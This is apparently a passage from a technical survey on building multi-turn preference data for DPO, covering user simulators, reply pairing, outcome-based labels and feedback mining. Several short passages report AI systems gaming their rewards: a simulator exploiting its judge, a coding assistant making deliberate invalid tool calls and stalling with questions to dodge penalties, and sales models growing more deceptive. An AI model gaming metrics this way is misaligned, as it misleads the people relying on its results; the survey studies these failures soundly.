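Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, on the user's side of WildChat to play the user, rather than prompting a chat model to do it. Given a summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far, UserLM-8b predicts the next user message. Training took 227 hours on four GPUs. An AI-text detector rated its opening messages 80% likely to be human, compared with 90% for real users' messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. As the assistant on maths and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

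Naous and colleagues take the lower score as the more realistic one. It may be, but UserLM-8b also left out more of the task information, and an assistant can't solve a problem without the details it needs. In the airline and retail tasks, Zhou and colleagues found UserLM-8b less like a human customer overall than GPT-4o. Trained simulators seem to phrase things more like human users than prompted ones do, but they are worse at keeping to the task.

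Gul and colleagues rewarded a simulator both for covering its goal and for fooling a detector. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because the simulator soon learned to beat a fixed one by writing longer messages. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the goal, ended properly and fooled at least one of three detectors, so even the 46.2% rests on a fairly lenient standard.

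Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a model judge as the detector. The judge sees a person's earlier messages, then her real next message beside a simulated one, and gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the simulated one looks like the human's). The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s,5) - 1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 means the simulator gains nothing from seeming more human than the real person, which in early experiments was a sign that it was exploiting the judge. People then tried the same test on chat messages and picked the simulated one 57% of the time, but they had already picked it 49% of the time before this training. Single messages are evidently hard to tell apart, and the test doesn't show how the simulator behaves over a whole session.

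Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, tested whole sessions with a mental health support chatbot called Ash. Their method also builds preference pairs, but the candidates are user messages. The user simulator first talks to chatbots, and a detector learns to distinguish these sessions from real ones. The team then finds the two messages in each session that most helped the detector identify it as simulated, and samples eight alternatives to each. An alternative that makes the session look more real becomes the chosen message, and one that makes it look less real becomes the rejected one. The team trains the simulator on these pairs with DPO, then repeats the cycle with a new detector.

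After three rounds, team members who knew the simulators picked out the real session 55% of the time, down from 67%. More usefully for a dataset builder, the simulator got better at predicting where chatbots fail. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between simulated and real failure rates rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after two rounds, and was 0.78 after three. Fourteen versions is a small sample for a correlation, and few builders have as many real sessions as Ash, whose simulator was trained on 160,000.

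In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra realism produces a better assistant. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and asked 283 people to compare them on writing tasks. The assistant trained with a role-playing chat model won 51% of comparisons against the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat won 58%. The study used reinforcement learning rather than DPO on fixed pairs, but the simulator has much the same role in producing the conversations.

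A builder who can't train a simulator can still improve the results. In an automatic test, Suh and colleagues found that starting each simulated conversation with a real user's opening message raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 55.4% to 59.9%. Adding personas, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement.

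### Which differences would corrupt a label

If a simulated user sends an unrealistic message before the reply being judged, the model trains on a strange context, but the label can still be right. Unrealistic behaviour after the reply is more dangerous if the simulator's reaction helps decide which reply wins. A simulator that thanks the assistant for everything makes good and bad replies harder to tell apart, but it doesn't favour either. Labels become systematically wrong when the simulator favours one reply in a way that a person wouldn't.

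Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured one such difference. The study compared real and simulated next messages in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its overall rate is too high, an error that might cancel out when replies are compared. But it also doesn't reproduce the 12.3-point difference in how often people push back depending on whether the assistant agrees with them.

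The simulator's objections depended more on whether the assistant was right than real users' did. After the assistant endorsed the user's view, the simulator objected 16% of the time if a model judge considered the assistant correct and 58% if not. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time. In one case, a user had argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated his claim, while the simulator playing him explained why it was wrong.

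Whether this spoils the label depends on its purpose. A simulated user who knows the facts may do better than a real one if the builder wants the more accurate reply to win, but its reaction is the wrong guide to how an actual customer will take an unwelcome correction. Not all models have this problem. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators responded to disagreement more like people do, although they objected too often overall. Huang relied on model judges throughout and did not assign the assistants' challenges at random, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

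Other differences are harder to defend for any purpose:

- **Volunteering information.** In the coffee-machine case, a simulated customer might announce in her first message that she wants a replacement by Friday. The clarifying question then looks like a waste of time.
- **Repairing the assistant's mistakes.** *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who debugs a program for the agent, although the real user had expected a finished application. A faulty reply can end in success this way.
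- **Praising unfinished work.** In another case from the same study, a simulated user called the result "perfect" when the requested image files did not exist.
- **Following the assistant off topic.** Naous and colleagues had the assistant suggest a different subject instead of answering. GPT-4o stuck to its original question in 71% of cases and UserLM-8b in 95%. A reply that dodges the question will therefore look better with GPT-4o as the user.
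- **Never leaving.** Prompted simulators rarely end a conversation when a person would. A reply that would have driven a customer away gets a second chance, and perhaps a happy ending.

A sensible check before using a simulator is to test whether its reactions to good and bad assistant behavior in real conversations change in the same direction as the real users' reactions. Comparing the average length or politeness of simulated and real messages would not reveal any of the faults in this list.

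### Whose replies to compare

Candidate replies can come from the model being trained (on-policy) or from other models. On-policy replies are attractive for DPO because the rejected reply contains mistakes the model actually makes, and the chosen reply is something it could plausibly have written. If another model supplies both, training may be wasted on lowering the probability of sentences the model would never have written.

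*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, kept the procedure fixed and changed the source of the replies. With its own replies, EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings. With replies from another model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero. But Graf and colleagues improved Olmo with their strong-against-weak pairs, in which both replies came from other models, so perhaps such replies work when the gap in quality is large and consistent.

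Borrowed pairs are also reusable. *DCRM* (2025) points out that a builder can train any number of models on a finished set without sampling or labelling again. On-policy pairs become outdated as soon as training changes the model. Refreshing them means calling the judge or reward model throughout training, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) identifies as a significant overhead. A common compromise is to sample one batch from the current model before training and mix it with an existing dataset. If the model trains on the two kinds in separate stages, the on-policy stage normally comes last. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) gives the likely reason, which is that the on-policy stage is meant to correct for training on unfamiliar replies, and finishing with more of them would undo that.

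In a multi-turn dataset, the context can be off-policy even when the replies are on-policy. If a builder samples fresh replies to a WildChat conversation, the history still contains GPT-3.5's earlier answers. A conversation is fully on-policy only if the model being trained wrote every assistant turn, in conversation with either a simulator or people.

### How many replies to sample, and which two to pair

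The standard recipe is to sample about five replies to each context, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested sample sizes from 5 to 200 on two Llama and two Mistral models. As the number of samples grew, results fluctuated or got worse, even though the best of 200 replies should be better than the best of five. Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined most clearly.

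To find out why, they sampled 200 replies per prompt and marked seven points in the range of scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) either side of it. They paired each point with every lower one to make 21 datasets, then trained all four models on each, producing 84 trained models. The best results generally came from pairing a reply near $\mu + 2\sigma$ with one near $\mu - 2\sigma$. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way had a win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a single-turn test, about three points higher than with the highest-lowest rule. Pairs whose scores were too close did badly, with a win rate of 34.6% when the rejected reply was at $\mu + \sigma$.

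So the best reply should be paired with a rejected reply that is not the worst available. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting. A plausible explanation is that the worst of 200 replies is atypical, so the model can learn to avoid it without learning much about ordinary mistakes.

Their recommended rule is simple. Take the chosen reply from all $n$ samples, and take the rejected reply as the lowest of five picked at random. An example with ten replies to the coffee-machine customer, scored out of 10, shows how it works:

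| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 5.3 |

In reply 9, the assistant asks whether she wants a refund or a replacement. In reply 5, it refunds her without asking. Reply 7 contains only the same apology, repeated four times. The highest-lowest rule pairs reply 9 with reply 7, which teaches the model not to repeat itself. Under the recommended rule, if the five randomly chosen replies are 1 to 5, the lowest-scoring is reply 5. Pairing it with reply 9 teaches the model to ask before refunding.

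The mean here is 5.5 and the standard deviation about 1.9, so $\mu - 2\sigma$ is 1.8, and the nearest reply is again number 7. The rule matters mostly to people who sample many replies. With only ten samples, the reply nearest $\mu - 2\sigma$ is often also the worst one, and the random five will include the worst reply half the time. With 200 samples, they will include it one time in 40.

The lowest of five scores only roughly approximates $\mu - 2\sigma$, the value Xiao and colleagues describe it as standing in for. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, while the lowest of 200 averages about $2.7\sigma$ below. The rule probably works because it avoids the extreme, and the exact position may matter less than the 21 datasets suggest.

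The gain from heavy sampling is also modest. With 400 samples, the new rule gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, against 42.0% for the highest-lowest rule. But another team had already reported 48.2% with the highest-lowest rule and five samples. Even 200 replies per instruction would mean generating and scoring nearly 13 million replies for a dataset the size of UltraFeedback. All of these tests used single-turn requests, so it is a guess that the rule carries over to replies in the middle of a conversation.

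*OffSeeker* (2026), which trained research agents on whole attempts at a task, paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest and kept only the pairs whose scores differed. In the coffee-machine example, this would give four pairs, with replies 9 and 3 each chosen over replies 5 and 7. This method produces more training data from the same samples, and one abnormal reply spoils only half the pairs. For most multi-turn projects, five to ten replies per context and a rule like either of these is a reasonable place to start. Any remaining money is probably better spent on more varied conversations, or on a scorer that can distinguish reply 9 from reply 5.

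## Labelling by recorded outcomes

Companies often record what happens after a conversation, such as whether a customer logged in after a sales call or whether a shopper bought anything. A dataset builder can use these records as labels without asking anyone which reply was better. But an outcome describes a whole conversation, whereas most preference pairs compare two replies. Each conversation also happens only once, so the records don't show how it would have ended if the agent had said something else.

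Gao and colleagues deal with both problems by pooling calls. Their method, Self-Preference, finds calls that had reached roughly the same point, groups them by what the agent said next, and compares how often the calls in each group succeeded.

### From phone calls to preference pairs

FinVolution records its calls as audio and then transcribes them. Gao and colleagues separate what the agents said from what the customers said and cluster the two sets independently, so that similar utterances share a label. They compare utterances both by wording and by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Each call then becomes a sequence of labels, such as "agent explains offer, customer hesitates, agent offers link". (In practice the labels are only cluster numbers.)

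Let $H$ be the labels of the three turns before an agent's reply, and $R$ the label of the reply itself. $Y=1$ means that the call succeeded, and $n$ counts calls. The conditional probability ratio, or CPR, compares the success rate after one type of reply with the success rate of the history as a whole:

$$V(H)=\frac{n(H,\,Y=1)}{n(H)} \qquad V(R,H)=\frac{n(H \text{ then } R,\,Y=1)}{n(H \text{ then } R)} \qquad \mathrm{CPR}(R,H)=\frac{V(R,H)}{V(H)}$$

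The agent's actual reply is the chosen reply. To get the rejected reply, the builder lists the other reply types that followed the same history, takes the type with the next-lower CPR, and draws a reply of that type at random.

Suppose that a customer hears about an offer and says she will think about it. This history occurs in 200 calls, of which 80 succeed, so $V(H)$ is 0.4. The agents responded in three ways:

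| Reply type | Calls | Successes | Success rate | CPR | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: offers to send a link to the app | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 1.50 | A chosen, B rejected |
| B: repeats the terms | 100 | 38 | 0.38 | 0.95 | B chosen, C rejected |
| C: offers to ring back | 50 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.60 | None |

B is rejected in 50 pairs with A but chosen in 100 pairs with C, although its success rate is below average. C is never chosen because no type ranks below it. The pairs are consistent with a single order, with A above B and B above C, and DPO only requires a label for which of two replies is better. Still, two thirds of the pairs train the model to prefer a below-average reply to a worse one, and no pair compares A with C, which differ most in success rate.

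The builder doesn't use the result of the individual call after computing the ratios. Of the 150 chosen replies, 82 come from calls that failed. Dividing by $V(H)$ doesn't change the pairs either, because every reply to the same history has the same divisor. The division would matter if the builder kept only pairs whose chosen reply had a CPR above 1, which would remove all the pairs in which B wins.

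### How many calls a label needs

The success rates of B and C differ by 14 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 29 points, so the two reply types could easily be equally good. A's lead over B is clearer, at 22 points with an interval from 5 to 39. Always pairing a reply with the next-lower one makes uncertain comparisons like B and C more common, because it selects the smallest gap available.

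Real histories are probably much rarer than the one in the example. Three turns contain six labels, so even 20 clusters for each speaker would allow 64 million possible sequences, while FinVolution's larger dataset has only 12,476 training calls. At worst, a history occurs twice, the agents reply differently, and one call succeeds. The CPRs are then 2 and 0, an apparently huge difference based on only two calls.

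Gao and colleagues mention neither a minimum number of calls nor a significance test. A builder could reasonably require, say, 30 calls for each reply type and a gap wider than its margin of error, but this would eliminate many pairs. Even without such a rule, only about a fifth of the replies with three turns before them became the chosen side of a pair, according to a rough calculation from the average call length.

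### What the pairs did for the model

The team built three datasets. They labelled a customer service call successful if the customer did not ask for a transfer to a human, and a marketing call successful if the customer logged in to the app afterwards.

| Dataset | Conversations | Succeeded | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 15,596 | 78% | 8,044 |
| Marketing | 7,140 | 40% | 5,426 |
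| Simulated marketing (public) | 2,943 | 40% | 2,045 |

They first trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate the agents, then applied DPO. Business experts scored customer-service replies from 300 dialogues, and their average for problem-solving rose from 4.72 to 6.36. GPT-4 scored the whole test set, and its average for the same criterion rose from 6.43 to 7.15. GPT-4's score for "conversion efficiency" rose from 4.71 to 5.96 on the real marketing calls, but only from 7.55 to 7.66 on the simulated calls.

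All of these results are ratings. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether fewer customers asked for a human or more of them logged in, though improving those outcomes was the reason for using business metrics. The raters also saw each reply after context from a recorded call, so the model never continued a conversation that its own earlier replies had shaped.

The improvement also extends to qualities that the business metric hardly measures. The experts' score for remembering and using the context rose from 5.09 to 6.42. Replies that solve problems may be better in other ways too. But the rejected reply, unlike the chosen one, may come from a different call, with a different customer and different details, so DPO could teach the model to stay consistent with the conversation whatever the outcomes were. A good control would be to shuffle the outcomes among the calls, rebuild the pairs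 and train again, because any gain that remained could not be due to the business metric.

The simulated data offers only ambiguous evidence. Qwen2.5-72B played both agent and customer, and the team assigned each outcome from a probability model designed to match the real business. If that probability model ignored what the agent said, the CPR differences were noise, and training on them should achieve little. The flat result would then count against the idea that mismatched contexts explain the gains elsewhere, because the simulated pairs also had mismatched contexts. However, the coherence score on this data was already 8.78 before DPO, which left less room to improve.

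### Why a high ratio does not prove that a reply works

Suppose now that the 200 customers in the example are of two kinds. Eighty are keen and log in 70% of the time whatever the agent says. The other 120 are reluctant and log in 20% of the time whatever the agent says. Both kinds say that they will think about it, so the transcripts look alike. But the agents can hear the difference, and they tend to offer the link to keen customers and a later call to reluctant ones:

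| Reply type | Keen customers | Reluctant customers | Expected successes | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: offers link | 40 | 10 | 28 + 2 = 30 | 1.50 |
| B: repeats terms | 36 | 64 | 25.2 + 12.8 = 38 | 0.95 |
| C: offers to ring back | 4 | 46 | 2.8 + 9.2 = 12 | 0.60 |

The successes and ratios are the same as before, but no reply had any effect. This is called confounding, in which something outside the data influences both the choice of reply and the outcome. Collecting more calls would reduce the sampling error, but the ratios would be just as misleading.

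*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) draws the same distinction for any training on recorded responses to text. In the notation used here, the call records give an estimate of $P(Y=1 \mid R,H)$, the chance of success among calls with history $H$ where agents gave reply $R$. The builder wants $P(Y(R)=1 \mid H)$, where $Y(R)$ is the outcome a call would have had if the agent had given that reply. The two are equal if, among calls with the same history, the choice of reply is unrelated to how likely the customer was to log in anyway.

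Human agents probably break this condition all the time, since responding to subtle cues is part of their job. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, give the example of "you're welcome", which people say after someone thanks them. The phrase correlates with good outcomes because grateful clients are usually satisfied, but saying it more often would not make clients more satisfied. Self-Preference should handle this case, because a customer who says thanks falls into a different cluster from one who complains. But it does not control for tone of voice or anything else the labels leave out.

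Zhang and her co-authors used 80 Crisis Text Line conversations from each of 4,861 counsellors. Crisis Text Line is a text-message service for people in distress. Conversations with more positive language from the counsellor had better outcomes, but most of this association seemed to come from the circumstances of the conversation, perhaps because people who are easier to help also give the counsellor more cheerful things to talk about. Longer conversations were also more likely to end properly, but only because abandoned conversations are short. Counsellors who tended to write longer messages or echo the texter's words still got better ratings after correction for circumstances.

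### What randomising or recording more would add

The cleanest remedy is to choose the reply at random. In the example, about 40% of the customers who received each reply type would then be keen, all three types would succeed about 40% of the time, and the false ranking would disappear.

Randomising replies is awkward with human staff, but chatbots already do some of it because language models normally sample their replies. A chatbot that receives only the transcript also cannot respond to tone of voice, so if the builder compares its replies to exactly the same input, the choice between them is random. Grouping inputs by three turns of cluster labels loses part of this advantage, because the chatbot's replies can depend on details that the labels omit.

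Comparing replies by their recorded outcomes takes many conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 38% and 24%, a builder needs about 170 calls for each reply type. For 45% against 40%, the builder needs about 1,500 for each type. These figures are for a single conversation history, so it would be more practical to randomise a general choice, such as whether to offer a link or ask a question, and pool the results over many histories.

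A small experiment can also correct predictions learned from a large set of ordinary logs. Lin and colleagues train a model to predict outcomes from the logs, then use randomised data to measure its errors and adjust for them. They tested this with data from an earlier experiment that had randomly assigned readers texts about the Hong Kong protests. To imitate severe confounding, they reversed the sign of every outcome that the prediction model learned from. A method that relied on the predictions alone then performed significantly worse, but the corrected method did not. With the true outcomes, using only the randomised data worked better still. The readers saw single texts, so the result supports the principle but is little evidence of how well it would work for replies in the middle of a call.

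Sometimes an organisation already assigns clients to staff at random. Crisis Text Line does this with texters and counsellors within a shift, so Zhang and colleagues compared counsellors who had worked the same shifts. They measured each counsellor's habits in one half of the conversations and the outcomes in the other half, so that one client's mood could not affect both. A call centre that assigns customers to agents at random could use the same method to estimate the effect of getting an agent who often offers links. This is close to the effect of offering a link, but it also includes whatever else such agents do well.

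Recording more about each call would also help, for instance the time of day, how the customer sounded, or whether she had called before. But each added detail makes identical histories, which are already rare, even rarer. With more than a few details, the builder would have to replace counting with a model that predicts success from everything known about the call, and that model could still adjust only for what someone recorded.

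Randomising after training instead tests whether the finished assistant improves the outcome. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports such a test for Javo, a sales agent based on Qwen3-32B. Its training included 190,000 pairs of seller replies from similar points in real conversations. The chosen reply came before some sign of progress, such as a booking, and the rejected one came before the customer stalled or left. These labels are open to the same confounding as FinVolution's, but the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to different versions of each site. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

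Among visitors who used the chat, Javo also converted 21.6% more than an agent running GPT-5.2 with the same interface and tools. The trial had no version of Javo without the preference pairs, so their contribution to this gain is unknown. In an offline sales test, imitation training raised the base model's score from 5.73 to 6.51, and the remaining training raised it to 7.01. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the paper reports no independent statistical review. Even so, it tests outcome-labelled pairs much more directly than ratings of individual replies do.

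### Tutoring: predicting the outcome of every candidate

Another option is to train a model on past outcomes and have it predict how each candidate reply would turn out. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025), the outcome is whether the student's next answer will be correct. For each point in a maths dialogue, the team collected candidate replies from a human tutor, GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models. Each candidate got a score

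$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda) r$$

where $y$ is the predicted probability of a correct answer and $r$ is GPT-4o's overall rating of the teaching, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rating covers points such as accuracy, useful hints and not giving away the answer. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and formed a pair only if two scores differed by more than 0.1, which produced 9,662 training pairs.

In one dialogue, a student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 per half dozen. The human tutor tells her to remember the cost and try again. After this reply, the predicted chance that she answers correctly is 0.33, and the reply's teaching rating is 4 out of 10. GPT-4o's reply explains the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total. Its predicted chance is 0.59 and its rating is 10. If we divide each rating by ten and average it with the predicted chance,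 the human's reply scores about 0.37 and GPT-4o's about 0.80, so GPT-4o's would be chosen.

After DPO, Llama 3.1 8B had an average predicted correctness of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o, and almost the same teaching rating (9.37 compared with 9.40). Its reply to the strawberry problem includes the easy question "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which has a predicted 0.84 chance of being answered correctly. Scarlatos and colleagues see this as a sensible way to break a problem into steps, and it may be. But easier questions are also the quickest way to get more correct answers, and the teaching rating is the only part of the score that discourages them.

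Because the same prediction model scores every candidate in the same context, the builder doesn't need 200 similar dialogues to make a comparison, but the quality of the labels depends on the model's predictions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the model ranks the correct one higher about 76% of the time. It was trained on dialogues in which GPT-3.5 played the students. The 0.65 also came from this model. Two university students ranked replies at 50 points by how likely each reply was to lead to a correct answer. On average they put the trained tutor first, but their rankings hardly agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that no real students used the tutor.

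### Shopping: purchases and corrections

A model can also learn from outcomes without preference pairs. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from a shopping assistant on JD.com, a Chinese retailer, to train Qwen3-8B in two stages.

The first stage used 6,303 sessions that had ended in a purchase. The model recommended a list of products, and its reward depended on the purchased item's position in that list, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0 if the item was missing. The second stage used 7,437 replies followed by a sign that something was wrong, usually a new requirement, a complaint or a rejection. The team gave a copy of the model the user's reaction and prompted it to consider how the earlier reply should have changed. The model in training, which was not given the reaction, then learned to match the copy's word-by-word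 probabilities.

| Training | Ranking score | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 55% |
| Purchases only | 0.639 | 57% |
| Corrections only | 0.442 | 60% |
| Purchases, then corrections | 0.651 | 60% |

The purchases account for nearly all the improvement in ranking, and the corrections account for most of the improvement in resolving problems. This makes sense because a purchase shows which product was right but not how the assistant should have handled an objection.

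Both figures come from old logs, and the purchase data leaves out every shopper who bought nothing. The model therefore learns which item a buyer wanted but not which replies lost a sale. People may also have bought an item partly because the old assistant recommended it.

A language model judged whether the new replies resolved the problem, and one of its judgments looks wrong. A user wanted only clothes that could arrive the same day. The original assistant had listed sets marked for next-day delivery. The trained model offered sets from some of the same brands and promised express delivery, and the judge accepted this as a solution.

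### Whose success the metric records

A business metric reflects what the company wants, which is not always what the customer wants. A call with "no transfer to a human" saves the company money and suits a customer whose problem the machine has solved. But the call also counts as a success if the customer gives up and hangs up, or never realises that she could ask for a person. If agents sometimes avoided transfers by being vague about that option, CPR would favour vague replies. Gao and colleagues also mention debt collection, where a call can end with the note "customer will repay", and labels based on that note could favour replies that pressure the customer.

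Other training set-ups show how this can go wrong. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The paper pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. However, the sales gain and the rise in deception come from different training methods. Perhaps more worrying, one method made Qwen3-8B's pitches no more successful but raised the share that misrepresented the product from 0.91% to 1.43%.

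In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how a live coding assistant from the software company Cursor, trained repeatedly on users' responses, learned to exploit its metric. At first the team discarded any example in which it made an invalid tool call, so the assistant learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. In the coffee-machine case, by contrast, asking a question was the better reply.

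A fixed set of logs is somewhat safer because the model can learn only the tricks that already appear in the conversations and cannot try out new ones against the metric. This protection weakens if the company deploys the model, collects new logs and trains again. Success rates without context pose a similar risk. A test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives a customer-service agent a memory in which one action has a 99.5% success rate and others have 10% or less, where success means a satisfaction score of at least 90. The customer then only asks about the exchange policy, which may have nothing to do with the situations where that action worked.

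One defence is to train on the rules as well as the outcomes. Javo's training included 34,000 examples of rules such as handing over to a human on request and not inventing discounts. Without them, it scored slightly higher on the offline sales test (7.13 instead of 7.01), but its score on a test of following store policy fell from 73 to 58. Tannenbaum also tracked returns, cancellations and complaints during the trial, and none rose. FinVolution could do something similar when it builds the pairs, for example by counting a customer-service call as successful only if the customer neither asked for a human nor rang back about the same problem within a week.

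## Labelling by what real users say next

A company that keeps no record of purchases or logins may still have its users' messages, and users often object when a reply is wrong. Suppose the assistant in the coffee-machine conversation refunds the full price in turn two. The customer replies that she wants a coffee machine by Saturday, not a refund. The assistant apologises and offers a replacement on Friday.

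A builder can turn this exchange into a preference pair without asking anyone to judge it. The context is everything up to the customer's second message. The refund becomes the rejected reply, and the replacement offer, moved back to turn two, becomes the chosen reply.

The label is right only if the complaint was fair and the revised reply would also have been better at the earlier point. The second condition is doubtful here because the assistant couldn't know in turn two that she wanted a replacement, and another customer might have preferred the money. The best reply was to ask her which she wanted, but neither reply in the pair contains a question.

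### How often users give feedback

WildChat is the main public source of such reactions. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a project at Meta, had GPT-4o sort its user messages into five kinds:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
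| Praise | 1.25% |

A re-attempt with feedback is a message in which the user refines the request, adds detail or criticises the reply. In WildChat, these make up 83.15% of messages after the fifth turn, so users in long conversations are mostly still trying to get what they asked for.

Counts of user feedback differ widely between studies. Excluding first requests, about 36% of the messages in this table are re-attempts with feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints in only 17% of 10,000 follow-up messages and praise in 1%. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and marked feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups. Much of the difference must come from definitions, since Liu and her co-authors count a rephrased request as feedback and Peng's team wanted something more explicit. All three teams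 found that praise is rare, so in practice these methods learn mostly from complaints.

### WildFeedback: turning complaints into pairs

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, a Microsoft project, started with 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations and built pairs in four steps:

1. GPT-4o checks each user message against 18 rubrics. Nine describe satisfaction, such as thanks, praise or a friendly goodbye. The other nine describe dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision, pointing out an error or wanting more detail.
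2. Where it finds dissatisfaction, the criticised reply becomes the rejected one, and everything before that reply becomes the context.
3. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted, for example short and direct answers.
4. GPT-4o answers the original request again, with the summary as an instruction and a further instruction to be safe. This answer becomes the chosen reply.

The procedure yielded 20,281 pairs, about one for every seven conversations. To check the first step, the team compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement among the experts themselves. The lower figure matters more because the rejected replies are identified from dissatisfaction.

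In each pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo or an earlier GPT-4 wrote the criticised reply, and the newer GPT-4o wrote the chosen one. A model trained on these pairs may therefore learn general differences between older and newer assistants as well as what users wanted.

A second version of the dataset avoids this problem. The model in training writes both replies, one with a summary of what the user wanted and one without it. Small models often failed to follow the summary, so the team had GPT-4o compare the two replies and kept only pairs in which it preferred the one written with the summary. This left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs, depending on the model. However, users never saw or criticised the rejected replies in this version.

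Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the chosen replies and then applied DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback prompts with new replies judged by GPT-4o. Each cell below gives the WildFeedback result first and the UltraFeedback result second. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates corrected for length.

| Model | Replies by | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
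|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | GPT-4o | 34.9 / 32.5 | 32.4 / 30.5 | 7.75 / 7.68 |
| Phi 3 | Itself | 29.0 / 27.2 | 30.1 / 28.7 | 7.42 / 7.40 |
| Llama 3 | GPT-4o | 34.2 / 32.2 | 32.9 / 32.6 | 7.57 / 7.49 |
| Llama 3 | Itself | 30.1 / 28.8 | 22.1 / 20.2 | 7.15 / 7.04 |
| Qwen 2 | GPT-4o | 39.4 / 40.6 | 27.9 / 27.6 | 7.60 / 7.66 |
| Qwen 2 | Itself | 42.6 / 38.3 | 36.1 / 29.2 | 8.02 / 7.72 |

The team concludes that WildFeedback consistently does better, which is mostly true of this table. But with GPT-4o's replies, Qwen 2 did better in two of the three tests when trained on UltraFeedback. Without the correction for length, UltraFeedback had the higher AlpacaEval win rate in three of the six comparisons. Many of the gaps are small. The tests also consist mainly of short, self-contained questions, so they are weak evidence about long conversations.

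A closer test used 540 held-out requests from WildChat users who had complained. Llama 3 trained on WildFeedback beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8% of the time. When the judge also saw a summary of what each user had wanted, the win rate rose to 50.8%. Using these summaries favours WildFeedback somewhat, because they came from the same process that produced its training data.

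### RLHI: rewrites and user profiles

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They wanted to train Llama-3.1-8B without using OpenAI's outputs, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant replies. As a result, a user's complaint may not fit the reply it now follows. For example, a user's request for statistics, written in response to ChatGPT, may now follow a Llama reply that already contains them.

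RLHI has two methods. In the first, user-guided rewrites, Llama revises its reply according to the user's feedback. The revision becomes the chosen reply and the original becomes the rejected one. The pair comes with a persona, a short summary of what the user seems to like, which Llama writes from the user's past conversations.

The second method, user-based rewards, covers requests that had no follow-up. Llama generates 64 replies, and a reward model scores them based on the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the pair, so the label depends on the reward model's prediction of what the user would have said.

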